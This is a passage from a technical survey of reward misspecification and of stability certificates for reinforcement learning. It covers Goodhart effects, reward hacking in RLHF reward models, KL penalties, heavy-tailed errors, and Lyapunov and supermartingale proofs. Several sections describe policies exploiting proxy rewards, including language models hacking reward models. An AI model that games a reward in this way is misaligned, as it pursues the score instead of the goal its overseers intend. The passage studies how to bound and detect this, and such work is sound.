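A proxy can also be good enough if its best policies are the right ones, even if it misjudges the rest. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the changes to a reward that preserve the set of optimal policies in a given environment:

- adding potential-based shaping;
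- multiplying the reward by a positive constant;
- moving reward between the possible next states of an action, as long as the action's average reward stays the same;
- any other change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state.

The last item covers all the others and has an exact form. A new reward R′ qualifies if there is some function Ψ of the state such that the average of

R′ + γΨ(next state)

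equals Ψ(present state) for every optimal action and is lower for every other action. Ψ is then the optimal value function under the new reward. So R′ can be a long way off in most places, provided that it never makes a wrong action look as good as a right one.

Moving reward between an action's possible next states is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action in a simulator leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 0 at X and 1 at Y average 0.5, and so do rewards of 10 and −9. If the same action on the real robot reaches X 60% of the time, the averages become 0.4 and 2.4. If the probabilities change for every action in every state, moving reward in this way can make any policy look optimal. This is a problem for anyone who learns a reward in a simulator and uses it on a real robot.

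The type of data also matters. Suppose every run lasts one step and people always prefer the outcome with the higher reward. Their choices then reveal only the order of the outcomes. If the true rewards of three outcomes are 0, 1 and 3, a learned reward of 0, 1 and 1.5 fits the choices equally well, but it wrongly rates the middle outcome above an even chance of the other two. Noisy choices contain more information, because how often people prefer one outcome shows how strongly they prefer it. This works only if the noise has the form that the learning algorithm assumes, and it may well not.

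These results also assume unlimited data. A real reward model will have errors outside the catalogue, and checking for them requires knowing which actions are optimal.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Training on a proxy often raises the true reward at first and lowers it later. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its time shares μ. The points for all policies form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are deterministic policies. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction.

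Suppose a baby is asleep in the bedroom, so cleaning the bedroom is worth −1, but the proxy still awards 1. The true return is 2p − q and the proxy return is 2p + q. If the robot visits the two rooms equally often, the solid is a square with sides p and q.

Training starts at the centre of the square, p = q = 0.5, where the true return is 0.5. It moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest and reaches the edge at p = 1, q = 0.75, where the true return is 1.25. Since p can't go any higher, only raising q can increase the proxy further. Training then moves along the edge to p = q = 1, and the true return falls to 1.

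The true reward always rises on the first leg if the angle between the two directions is below 90° and training starts inside the solid. Each time the path meets a new face it bends, and the true reward may start to fall. The proxy gain per unit of distance also drops at each bend, which gives Karwowski and colleagues their rule for stopping early. Stop as soon as

proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's direction

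where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards. In the example, the angle is 53°, its sine is 0.8 and the length is √5, so the threshold is about 1.79. The first leg gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains 1. Training stops at the edge, exactly where the true return peaks.

The guarantee covers every true reward within θ of the proxy, which makes the rule cautious. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward fell late in training in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented this in every experiment when θ was correct, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If θ is too small, the protection can disappear. In the example, a designer who believed the angle was at most 20° would get a threshold of 0.76 and continue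 to the corner.

A trustworthy estimate of the angle θ seems hard to get for a large reward model. θ depends on the two rewards in all states, including those that no sensible policy visits. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, so a reward model could be accurate on everything people write and still be at a large angle to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgements, but an estimate based on ordinary text would miss the model's errors on gibberish.

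*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) concerns methods that leave the model unchanged and select among its responses, for example by taking the highest-scoring of n. Its theorem is that, as selection gets stronger, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, at a *hacking threshold*. The only stated assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded, which seems too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses that score between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 1 for the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. When the highest-scoring of n responses is chosen, the average true reward is 0.41 for n = 1, 0.63 for n = 4, 0.30 for n = 20 and 0.63 again for n = 100, so it reverses twice. The theorem does hold if the average true reward of responses with a given score reverses at most once as that score rises.

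### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that the proxy correlate with the true reward under the base policy is easier to meet than a bound on the angle. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if this correlation is r, with r above 0. In situations that the base policy never meets, the proxy can be wrong by any amount. To measure how far a new policy strays, they use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the time shares of the two policies:

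χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_base)² / μ_base

They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under the base policy.

The proof starts by putting both rewards in standard units and subtracting r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the time shares can move the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Rearranging this bound gives the theorem.

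In the earlier example, the score is 100 too high in one situation, which the base policy meets once in 10,000 steps. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to the situation, r is still about 0.71. A policy that spends half its time in that situation raises its score by 50, or about 35 of the score's standard deviations, without raising the true reward. χ² is about 2,500, so the penalty is √(0.5 × 2,500), which is also about 35. The theorem therefore guarantees a gain of zero, which matches the true gain.

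A learned reward model can plausibly meet the correlation assumption. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if its mean squared error on the base policy's data is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. A designer can estimate this from a sample if they have a trustworthy measure of the true reward. The theorem also requires that the new policy do only things that the base policy sometimes does. Language models technically satisfy this because they give every possible word some probability, but χ² can be enormous when that probability is tiny.

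A policy that brings the right-hand side above zero is certain to beat the base policy, but such a policy may not exist. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves both rewards but no policy brings the right-hand side above zero.

A tighter bound wouldn't fix this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain in standard units, the true gain in the worst case is

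r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

This bound is never below Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, but a little algebra shows that both are positive for exactly the same policies, those with g above √((1 − r²) × χ²). For r = 0.9, the proxy gain g must exceed 0.44 × √χ². So in the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues constructed, a designer who knows only r can't be sure that any policy is an improvement.

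### Penalties on choices of action

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on choices of action alone, such as the usual KL penalty, can guarantee an improvement in general. The theorem covers any penalty that is an increasing function of a divergence from a broad family, which includes KL and χ². For each such penalty, there is an environment where a policy raises the penalised proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

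The construction relies on small changes that add up over a long run. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the base policy moves from a good state to a permanent bad one with 1% probability per step, while a new policy does so with 2% probability. The KL divergence between the policies in the good state is only about 0.004, but the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from 50% to 66%. With γ = 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the shares are almost the same and the divergence is a tenth as large.

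In the blood glucose simulator, the best action-based KL penalty gave a true reward of −73,400, slightly worse than the base policy's −72,600. A χ² penalty on time shares gave −47,600, and training with no penalty gave −599,000. But both penalty results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which to pick.

For a chatbot that writes a single response to a prompt, the KL divergence between action choices equals the KL divergence between time shares, because each text can arise from only one sequence of words. An agent that uses tools or holds a long conversation doesn't meet this condition, since its next state also depends on what the tools and the user do.

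### Errors with heavy tails

Even for a single response, a KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally gives an extremely high score. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the sum of the true reward and an error. Scores are *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Their setting assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the return depends only on the final state, as is true of a single chatbot response.

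Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³ for large x, so that the base policy scores above a million once in 10¹⁸ responses. Suppose also that a new policy scores above a million once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is higher by at least 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. A higher threshold would give the same increase with a smaller divergence. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. If scores are normally distributed, raising their average by 10 standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

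The new policy's χ² divergence is about 100 million, so a χ² penalty would rule it out. But Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem requires a finite variance, and the variance would be infinite if the chance of a score above x were 1/x².

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 30,000 random strings and 16,000 chatbot responses mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's scores on random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with unusually high scores found nothing worth exploiting, because using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence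 of 13. Both models are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings.

Light tails are reassuring only if the error is also independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the two are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. But experiments have found that the true reward falls under heavy optimisation, which they attribute to dependence between the error and the true reward. Suppose quality is normally distributed and the reward model is noisy only for responses within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all the highest scores then come from these mediocre responses, because a large positive error is far more common than outstanding quality. As the designer raises the score required to pass, the average quality of the responses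 that pass ends up no more than one standard deviation above the mean.

Heavy-tailed errors can also do more harm when they depend on the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. When the errors are independent of the goal and the goal is light-tailed, heavy-tailed errors produce the weak form. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and gives a case where heavy-tailed errors produce the strong form. Within that family of heavy-tailed errors, the goal deteriorates faster when the tail is lighter. A designer therefore can't judge the danger from the tail alone, and a histogram of scores doesn't show how errors relate to quality.

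Some remedies don't rely on the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. Its method steers training toward policies whose reward barely changes when their parameters change slightly, because the paper argues that the reward model is more accurate there. The method therefore depends on how closely this flatness tracks accuracy for the reward model being used.

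Kwa and colleagues point out that capping the reward also removes the heavy tail. This works well if extreme scores are always errors. But a stock-trading system's real profits and losses are heavy-tailed, so a cap would remove any incentive to pursue the largest profits or avoid the largest losses.

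## Conditions under which a function proves that the goal is reached

A certificate has to meet its conditions at every state in a region. A high average return doesn't prove that a policy reaches its goal, because the average can be high even if the policy fails from some states. The conditions are simplest when the same action in the same state always has the same result.

### Lyapunov functions

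Fix a policy, write f(x) for the state that follows x, and put the goal at x = 0, where the system stays once it gets there. A Lyapunov function V is continuous, equals 0 at the goal, and satisfies

V(x) > 0 and V(f(x)) < V(x)

at every other state in some region around the goal. Bof, Carli and Schenato (2018), in *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*, prove that runs starting close enough to the goal then converge to it.

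Suppose that f is continuous and that a run starts at a state with V = c. Suppose also that the states with V ≤ c form a closed and bounded set inside the region, and that no single step from this set leaves the region. The proof then has four steps:

1. V falls at every step, so the run never leaves the set of states with V ≤ c.
2. The values of V keep falling but can't go below 0, so they approach some limit L, which is at least 0.
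3. Suppose L were above 0. The run would then stay among the states where V is between L and c. This set is closed and bounded and excludes the goal, so the drop V(x) − V(f(x)), which is continuous and positive there, has a smallest value m > 0. After more than c/m steps V would be negative, which is impossible. So L = 0.
4. Outside any small ball around the goal, V has a positive minimum on the set. Once V is below that minimum, the state must be inside the ball. The balls can be as small as we like, so the run converges to the goal. ∎

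Step 3 requires V to fall at every state, including those that a run never visits. Suppose V(x) = x, and each step takes any state above 1 halfway to 1. A run from 2 goes through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. V falls at every state the run visits, but the run never gets below 1. The condition fails only at x = 1, where the system stands still, and the run never reaches that state.

The theorem guarantees convergence, but not in a finite number of steps. If V falls by at least a fixed ε at every step outside a target region, the system reaches that region within V₀/ε steps, where V₀ is the starting value of V. The earlier thermostat example works this way.

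A partial converse also holds. Bof and colleagues show that if a system converges exponentially fast, the sum of the squared distances from the goal over the next N states is a Lyapunov function for a large enough N. So every such system has a certificate, and a failed search for one doesn't show that the policy is bad.

### Sublevel sets and the region of attraction

The states with V ≤ c form a *sublevel set* of V. If V falls throughout a sublevel set that meets the conditions of the proof, every run that starts there converges, so the set lies inside the region of attraction.

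A system can fail to reach the goal even if V falls at the starting state. Suppose V is again the number of degrees outside the comfortable band from 68 to 72°F, but the thermostat's heater has a fault and cuts out between 50 and 55°F. At 45°F the heater works and V falls, but the room warms only to 50°F, where the heater cuts out, and then hovers there. The largest usable sublevel set is V ≤ 12, which covers 56 to 84°F, because V ≤ 13 would include 55°F, where the heater doesn't work.

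This set is smaller than the true region of attraction. A room at 88°F would also cool to the comfortable band, but V is 16 there, and every sublevel set that contains 88°F also contains the faulty temperatures. A function that counted each degree of excess heat as half a degree would cover 88°F too. The size of the region that a designer can prove safe therefore depends on both V and the policy.

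### Systems with chance

Now suppose the heater works but the house is draughty. With the heater on, the room warms by one degree with probability 0.8 and cools by one degree with probability 0.2 at each step. No function of the temperature can fall at every step, because gusts can return the room to an earlier temperature.

Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, use a condition from proofs that randomised computer programs halt. V must be non-negative, and for some fixed ε > 0,

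expected next value of V ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target. They prove that the system then reaches the target with probability 1, and that the expected number of steps is at most V(x₀)/ε, where x₀ is the starting state.

To see why, stop each run when it reaches the target. Until then, every step lowers V by at least ε on average. By time t, the average total fall is therefore at least ε times the average number of steps taken. V can't fall by more than V(x₀) in total, so the average number of steps taken by time t is at most V(x₀)/ε, however large t is. If a fraction q of runs never arrived, the average would be at least q × t, which grows without limit. So q must be zero. ∎

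In the draughty house, the expected fall is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 degrees per step. A room at 60°F has V = 8, so the average time to become comfortable is at most 8/0.6, or 13.3 steps. The chance that it takes 100 steps or more is at most 8/(0.6 × 100), or 13%. Lechner and colleagues also prove a sharper bound for systems that can't jump far in one step, which lowers this limit to 0.6%.

The fixed ε serves the same purpose as the smallest drop m in the earlier proof. Without it, the expected falls could shrink so fast that their sum never reached V(x₀). The fixed ε also makes the function easier to learn. Older definitions for systems with chance required V to equal 0 throughout the target, which is awkward for a neural network. With a fixed ε, V can take any non-negative values there. If a network's output is sometimes negative, adding a constant can make it non-negative without changing any of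 the differences.

### Reaching the goal without entering unsafe states

A system can be certain to arrive and still do damage on the way. Suppose the pipes in the draughty house freeze at 50°F. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, define a *reach-avoid supermartingale* for a required probability p below 1. It is a continuous function V that meets four conditions:

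1. V is at least 0 at every state.
2. V is at most 1 at every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state.
4. At every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected next value of V is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

From every starting state, the system then has a probability of at least p of reaching the target without entering an unsafe state. For p = 0.9, V must be at least 10 at the unsafe states.

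The proof stops each run when it reaches the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − p). One of the two happens with probability 1, by the argument in the previous section. V starts at no more than 1 and its average never rises, so its average when the run stops is at most 1. If a fraction q of runs stop at the high level, that average is also at least q/(1 − p). It follows that q is at most 1 − p. The other runs reach the target, and V never got high enough on the way for them to have entered an unsafe state. ∎

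The strength of the bound depends heavily on V. In the draughty house, V could be the number of degrees below 68°F, divided by 8 so that it equals 1 at the starting temperature of 60°F. At 50°F it equals 18/8 = 2.25, which proves only a probability of at least 56% that the room becomes comfortable before the pipes freeze. Another choice is a function that equals 1 at 60°F and doubles with each degree of cooling. Its expected next value is 0.8 × ½ + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8 times its present value, so it falls on average at every step. At 50°F it equals 1,024, which proves a probability of at least 99.9%. Both functions rank the temperatures in the same order, so they would be equally good certificates for a system without chance.

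Žikelić and colleagues found a similar difference when they trained neural networks for V and the policy together and had a program check the conditions. When training included the unsafe states, they proved probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-variable system, 92.1% for balancing a pendulum and 90.4% for avoiding collisions. When they trained V for arrival alone and rescaled it afterwards, they proved 83.4% and 47.9% for the first two tasks and obtained no proof for the third.

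The method can't prove that a system avoids the unsafe states with probability 1, because 1/(1 − p) is infinite when p = 1. It also covers only the first arrival at the target, and the system might leave again. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) adds a condition for staying. Inside the target, V must have two further levels, α and a higher level β, and must be expected to fall wherever it is above α. Once V has dropped to α, the chance that it ever rises to β is at most α/β, so the system stays in the target with probability at least 1 − α/β. These certificates apply to systems that move continuously. A proof about a step-by-step simulation isn't valid for such systems, because the simulation only approximates their motion.

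### Whether a value function is already a certificate

Reinforcement learning algorithms often train a critic anyway, so it would be convenient if the value function were a certificate. Suppose the policy pays a cost ℓ(x) at each step, which is positive everywhere except at the goal. Let V be the total discounted cost, and assume for now that there is no chance involved. Then V(x) = ℓ(x) + γV(f(x)), which rearranges to

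V(f(x)) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x)] / γ

With γ = 1, V falls at each step by the cost of that step. If V is finite and continuous, it is a Lyapunov function.

With γ below 1, the term (1 − γ)V(x) is a weighted average of the present cost and all later costs, so V falls only when the present cost is above that average. This condition can fail when costs must rise before they fall. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 1 now, 5 on the next step and 0 after that because it has reached the goal. With γ = 0.5, the values along its path are 3.5, 5 and 0, so V rises on the first step of a successful run. With γ = 0.9, they are 5.5, 5 and 0, so V falls on both steps.

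*Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition of this kind and splits V into the optimal cost and the amount by which the policy falls short of it. The worse the policy, the closer γ has to be to 1. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) proves a counterpart for noisy systems in continuous time, where the cost far from the goal has to exceed the discount rate times V by some margin. A designer can also choose the cost so that the condition holds. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the cost from a Lyapunov function, so the designer must already have a certificate, and proves that runs can't leave the sublevel sets of the resulting value function.

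### An exact value function for a policy that diverges

Discounting can spoil the certificate and, worse, make a policy optimal even though it never reaches the goal. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) illustrates this with a system whose state is a single number x. The policy chooses a number u, the next state is 2x + u, and each step incurs a penalty of x² + u². The goal is x = 0. If the policy always chooses u = 0, x doubles at every step.

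The optimal value function has the form V(x) = Px² for some number P. The best u minimises

x² + u² + γP(2x + u)²

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), so the next state is 2x/(1 + γP). Substituting this u into the cost gives an equation for P:

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0

The state shrinks only if γP is greater than 1, and the equation shows that this happens exactly when γ is greater than 1/3.

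| γ | Optimal u | Each step multiplies x by | V(x) | Each step multiplies V by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38 | 2.24x² | 1.91 |
| 1/3 | −x | 1 | 3x² | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72 | 3.56x² | 0.52 |
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38 | 4.24x² | 0.15 |

At γ = 0.2, a run that starts at x = 1 passes 25 after ten steps and keeps growing. Its total discounted cost is only 2.24, because at each step the cost grows by a factor of 1.91 while discounting multiplies it by 0.2. No policy has a lower discounted cost. A critic could therefore learn this value function with zero prediction error at every state while the system diverges. Checking whether V decreases would reveal the problem immediately, since V nearly doubles at every step.

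de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, explain what the discounted value function does prove for systems of this type, where the next state is linear in the state and the action and the cost is quadratic. It is a Lyapunov function for an imaginary system in which every step also multiplies the state by √γ. At γ = 0.2, the multiplier in the imaginary system is 1.38 × 0.45 = 0.62, so that system converges, but the real one doesn't.

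Their own example has two state variables and converges if the policy does nothing. The optimal policy makes it diverge when γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. For the starting state they tested, a policy that makes the system converge has a discounted cost less than 0.1% higher, so the discounted cost hardly distinguishes the two policies.

The example also shows that a policy can converge even if its value function isn't a certificate. The optimal policy converges for every γ above 0.12, but its value function falls at every state only when γ is at least 0.97. Between these thresholds, the value function rises at some states even though it is exact.

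### Repairing the value function

Long and colleagues change both the function and the condition. They add a residual term to the value function, and they let the sum rise for a while, provided that a weighted average of its next M values is below its present value:

(1/M) × [σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states, and the weights σ are non-negative and average at least 1.

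The robot's values of 3.5, 5 and 0 meet this condition without a residual. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 1, the average of the next two values is 2.5, which is below 3.5. A residual alone would also work, because adding 2.5 to the first state's value gives the undiscounted costs 6, 5 and 0, which fall at every step.

The condition still implies convergence. Since the weights average at least 1, at least one of the next M values of V must be below the current value. Applying the condition again from that state, and repeating, gives a sequence of states at most M steps apart along which V keeps falling. The ordinary Lyapunov argument applies to that sequence. If the policy and the system respond smoothly enough, the states in between can't move far from those in the sequence.

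When all the weights are above some positive minimum, Long and colleagues can also turn V into an ordinary Lyapunov function by adding discounted future values to it. For the robot, V(x) + 0.4 × V(next state) gives 5.5, 5 and 0. So with such weights, an ordinary Lyapunov function can prove anything the new condition can, but a V that meets the new condition is easier to find.

For the system with next state 2x + u, an earlier single-step test by Romain Postoyan and colleagues, which uses a residual, proves convergence for γ above 0.8090. Long and colleagues lower the proved threshold to 0.6229 by using two steps with weights of 1.54 and 0.46. Using more steps brings the proved threshold closer to the true threshold of 1/3.

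These numbers measure how loose the test is and don't show that the value function needs repair in this example. As the table shows, V = Px² falls whenever x shrinks, so the plain value function is a Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3. The test is too loose to detect this because it covers a range of discount factors at once and uses the solution for γ = 1 in place of the policy for each γ.

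De Brusse and colleagues prove that, for linear systems, the optimal policy converges if and only if adding some quadratic term, which may be negative in places, turns γ times the value function into a Lyapunov function. A suitable term therefore exists whenever the policy converges, but it may contribute more to the Lyapunov function than the value function does. This is because every linear system that converges has a quadratic Lyapunov function, and we can always write that function as γ times the value function plus such a term.

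### Results on trained policies

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues use neural networks for the residual and the weights. They started from policies that standard reinforcement learning algorithms had trained for two simulated tasks. In one, a motor too weak to lift a pendulum directly has to swing it back and forth until it stands upright. In the other, a moving cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. They trained the two networks to remove violations of the condition at sampled states, looking 15 steps ahead for the pendulum and 20 for the cart.

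They then tested the condition at randomly sampled states, 10,000 for the pendulum and a million for the cart, and found no violations. The results cover three policies for the pendulum but only two for the cart, because a third cart policy failed from some starting states.

The paper checked only a sample of states, although it describes this as certifying the policies. With no violations among 10,000 random states, up to 0.03% of all states could still violate the condition, at 95% confidence. The check also excluded a small ball around the goal, because trained policies often settle near the goal rather than exactly on it. Even a complete proof of the tested condition would therefore show only that the system gets close to the goal.

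Long and colleagues do have formal proofs, but for different systems. They trained small neural-network controllers together with new Lyapunov functions, without using a value function from reinforcement learning. A verifier then checked the condition over a whole region. The table gives the volume of the region from which they proved convergence for different values of M, the number of steps in the condition.

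| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| Flying drone in two dimensions | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The multi-step condition more than doubled the proved region for the pendulum but added only about 10% for the other two systems. It also slowed the proofs, because the verifier must bound every state in between. The controllers had at most four layers of eight units each, and the weights σ were fixed numbers. Long and colleagues say that proofs for policies from reinforcement learning with learned weights are still too demanding for present tools. Their formal proofs therefore support the multi-step condition, but only the sample checks support building a certificate from a trained critic.

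### A reward whose value function is a certificate

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, choose the reward so that discounting does no harm. The policy receives 1 for every step at which it is in the target and 0 otherwise. Its value V is then at most 1/(1 − γ), the value of being in the target forever. They prove that

W = 1/(1 − γ) − V

is a certificate that the system keeps returning to the target, with probability 1, under three assumptions. The system never leaves the region in question, the policy reaches the target from every state there with probability 1, and the expected number of steps needed is at most some fixed number H.

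The proof is short. Outside the target there is no reward, so V(x) is γ times the expected next value of V. The expected next value is therefore V(x)/γ, which means that V rises on average by

V(x) × (1 − γ)/γ

and W falls by the same amount. Reaching the target earns at least 1, so V(x) is at least the average of γ raised to the number of steps needed, and that average is at least γ^H. W therefore falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) at every state outside the target. ∎

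This works for every γ between 0 and 1 because of the earlier rule that, under discounting, V falls when the present cost is above the average of present and future costs. W is the expected discounted number of steps spent outside the target, so it is the value function for a cost of 1 per step there. Outside the target, the present cost is therefore already the highest possible.

Abate and colleagues tested the theorem on a slippery 20-by-20 grid with eight tasks, such as reaching one zone while avoiding holes, or visiting two zones repeatedly. The more complicated tasks need a more elaborate reward. For each task, they computed exact values for one policy that always succeeds and one that doesn't. The resulting functions passed the check for all eight policies that always succeed and failed it for the other eight, whose chances of success ranged from 2% to 83%.

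The theorem assumes that the policy reaches the target with probability 1, which is what a designer wants to prove, so it doesn't certify an arbitrary critic. In practice, a designer can use it to find a promising candidate, which still has to pass a check at every state. If the candidate passes, the proof is valid however the designer found it, even if none of the theorem's assumptions were known to hold.

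A value that rises at most states is also weak evidence that the policy succeeds. By the calculation above, V rises on average at every state outside the target where V is positive, however small the chance of success. Suppose γ = 0.99, and from state A the policy enters the target and stays there with probability 1%, and otherwise falls into a pit it cannot leave. V is 100 in the target and 0 in the pit, so the expected next value is 1. V is 0.99 at A, so it rises by 0.01 on average. The check fails only in the pit, where V stays at 0. A designer who tested this exact value function only on states from successful runs would find no violation, though the policy fails 99% of the time.

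### How accurate a critic has to be

Abate and colleagues leave open how errors in an estimated value function affect the certificate. Their margin allows a rough calculation, which doesn't appear in their paper. Take γ = 0.99 and suppose that the policy needs at most 100 steps on average to reach the target. The guaranteed margin is

(1 − γ)γ⁹⁹ = 0.01 × 0.37 ≈ 0.0037

If a critic is within e of the true value at every state, it could be e too high at the present state and e too low at the next ones, and so understate the expected rise by as much as 2e. The critic is sure to pass the check if 2e is below 0.0037, which means e is below about 0.0018. Since the values run up to 100, this guarantee requires an error of less than 2 parts in 100,000 of the scale.

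A discount factor of γ = 0.99 gives the largest margin for 100 steps. At γ = 0.9 the margin is about 0.000003, and at γ = 0.999 it is about 0.0009 on a scale that runs to 1,000. The largest possible margin is smaller for longer tasks. For 1,000 steps it is about 0.0004, at γ = 0.999.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the system never leaves the target once it arrives. Reaching the target is then worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100 instead of at least 1, which raises the margin to γ⁹⁹, or about 0.37. An error below 0.18 is enough, although that is less than 0.2% of the scale.

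These figures are sufficient but not necessary, since only differences between successive states matter. A critic that is 10 too high everywhere passes the check because the error cancels. A critic whose error alternates between +0.002 and −0.002 from one state to the next may fail, even though its average squared error, the usual measure of a critic's accuracy, is far lower.

When a critic fails the check, the cause is hard to identify. The policy may fail to reach the target from some states, or it may succeed from every state while the critic has a small error in one place. Abate and colleagues list diagnosing and correcting such errors as an open problem.

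## Reinforcement learning with Lyapunov constraints

The conditions in the previous section apply to a fixed policy. During training, a policy changes with every update and tries actions that may turn out badly. Several research groups have therefore built a Lyapunov function into the learning algorithm. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) cites applications including cooling data centres and steering uncrewed boats. Some of these algorithms come with a proof that covers every moment of training, while others only make violations of the Lyapunov condition less common.

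### Choosing among safe controllers

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002), an engineer designs a Lyapunov function L and a few controllers, each of which lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ per step until the system reaches the goal. The learner only chooses which controller to run next. From a state s, the system therefore reaches the goal within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. This bound holds however the learner chooses, even if its choices are random or its critic is badly wrong.

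They tested this on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. On their energy scale, the pendulum has energy 0 when it hangs at rest and 2 when it balances upright. At an energy of exactly 2, it coasts to the top with the motor off, so they set L to 2 minus the energy. Two of the controllers added energy by pushing in the direction of motion, one at full torque and one at half.

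Four learners with different sets of controllers tried to get the pendulum upright as fast as possible, with 25 training runs each. All but the fourth switched automatically to coasting when the pendulum's energy reached 2.

| Controllers available | Success in first ten test trials | Mean time in last 1,000 test trials | Longest test trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two that raise energy | 100% | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
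| The same two, plus constant torque in either direction | 96% | 19.8 s | Timed out |
| Constant torque only | 82% | 19.5 s | Timed out |
| Constant torque and a balancing controller, no coasting | 50% | 18.7 s | Timed out |

The first learner reached the goal in every trial, but it ended up the slowest of the learners. The fastest way to gain energy includes braking hard near the end of each swing, so that the pendulum turns round sooner. This briefly lowers the energy, so the Lyapunov constraint rules it out. The learner was still faster than the full-torque controller alone, which took 24.8 seconds.

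The second learner could raise the energy but didn't have to. A second theorem covers such cases. If L has an upper limit and every step has at least some fixed probability of lowering it by Δ, the system reaches the goal with probability 1, because enough such steps eventually occur in a row. During training, this learner chose a random action one time in ten, which was enough to meet the condition, and no training trial took longer than 81 seconds. The test trials had no random actions, so the guarantee did not cover the learned policy, and some of these trials timed out at 900 seconds.

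The second theorem also gives little idea of how long arrival takes. If the proof needs ten successful steps in a row and each has a 5% chance of success, a series of ten succeeds about once in 10 trillion attempts.

Both guarantees depend on having a suitable L and controllers that lower it. A pendulum's energy yields an L with almost no extra work, but most tasks have no such quantity.

### Expanding a safe region with data

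Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, allow part of the system's equations to be unknown. They start with a Lyapunov function V, a rough model of the system, and a policy that is safe in a small region. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model that gives an error bar with each prediction, learns how the real system differs from the rough model. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

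1. Improve the policy.
2. Find the largest sublevel set in which V falls even at the pessimistic end of the error bars.
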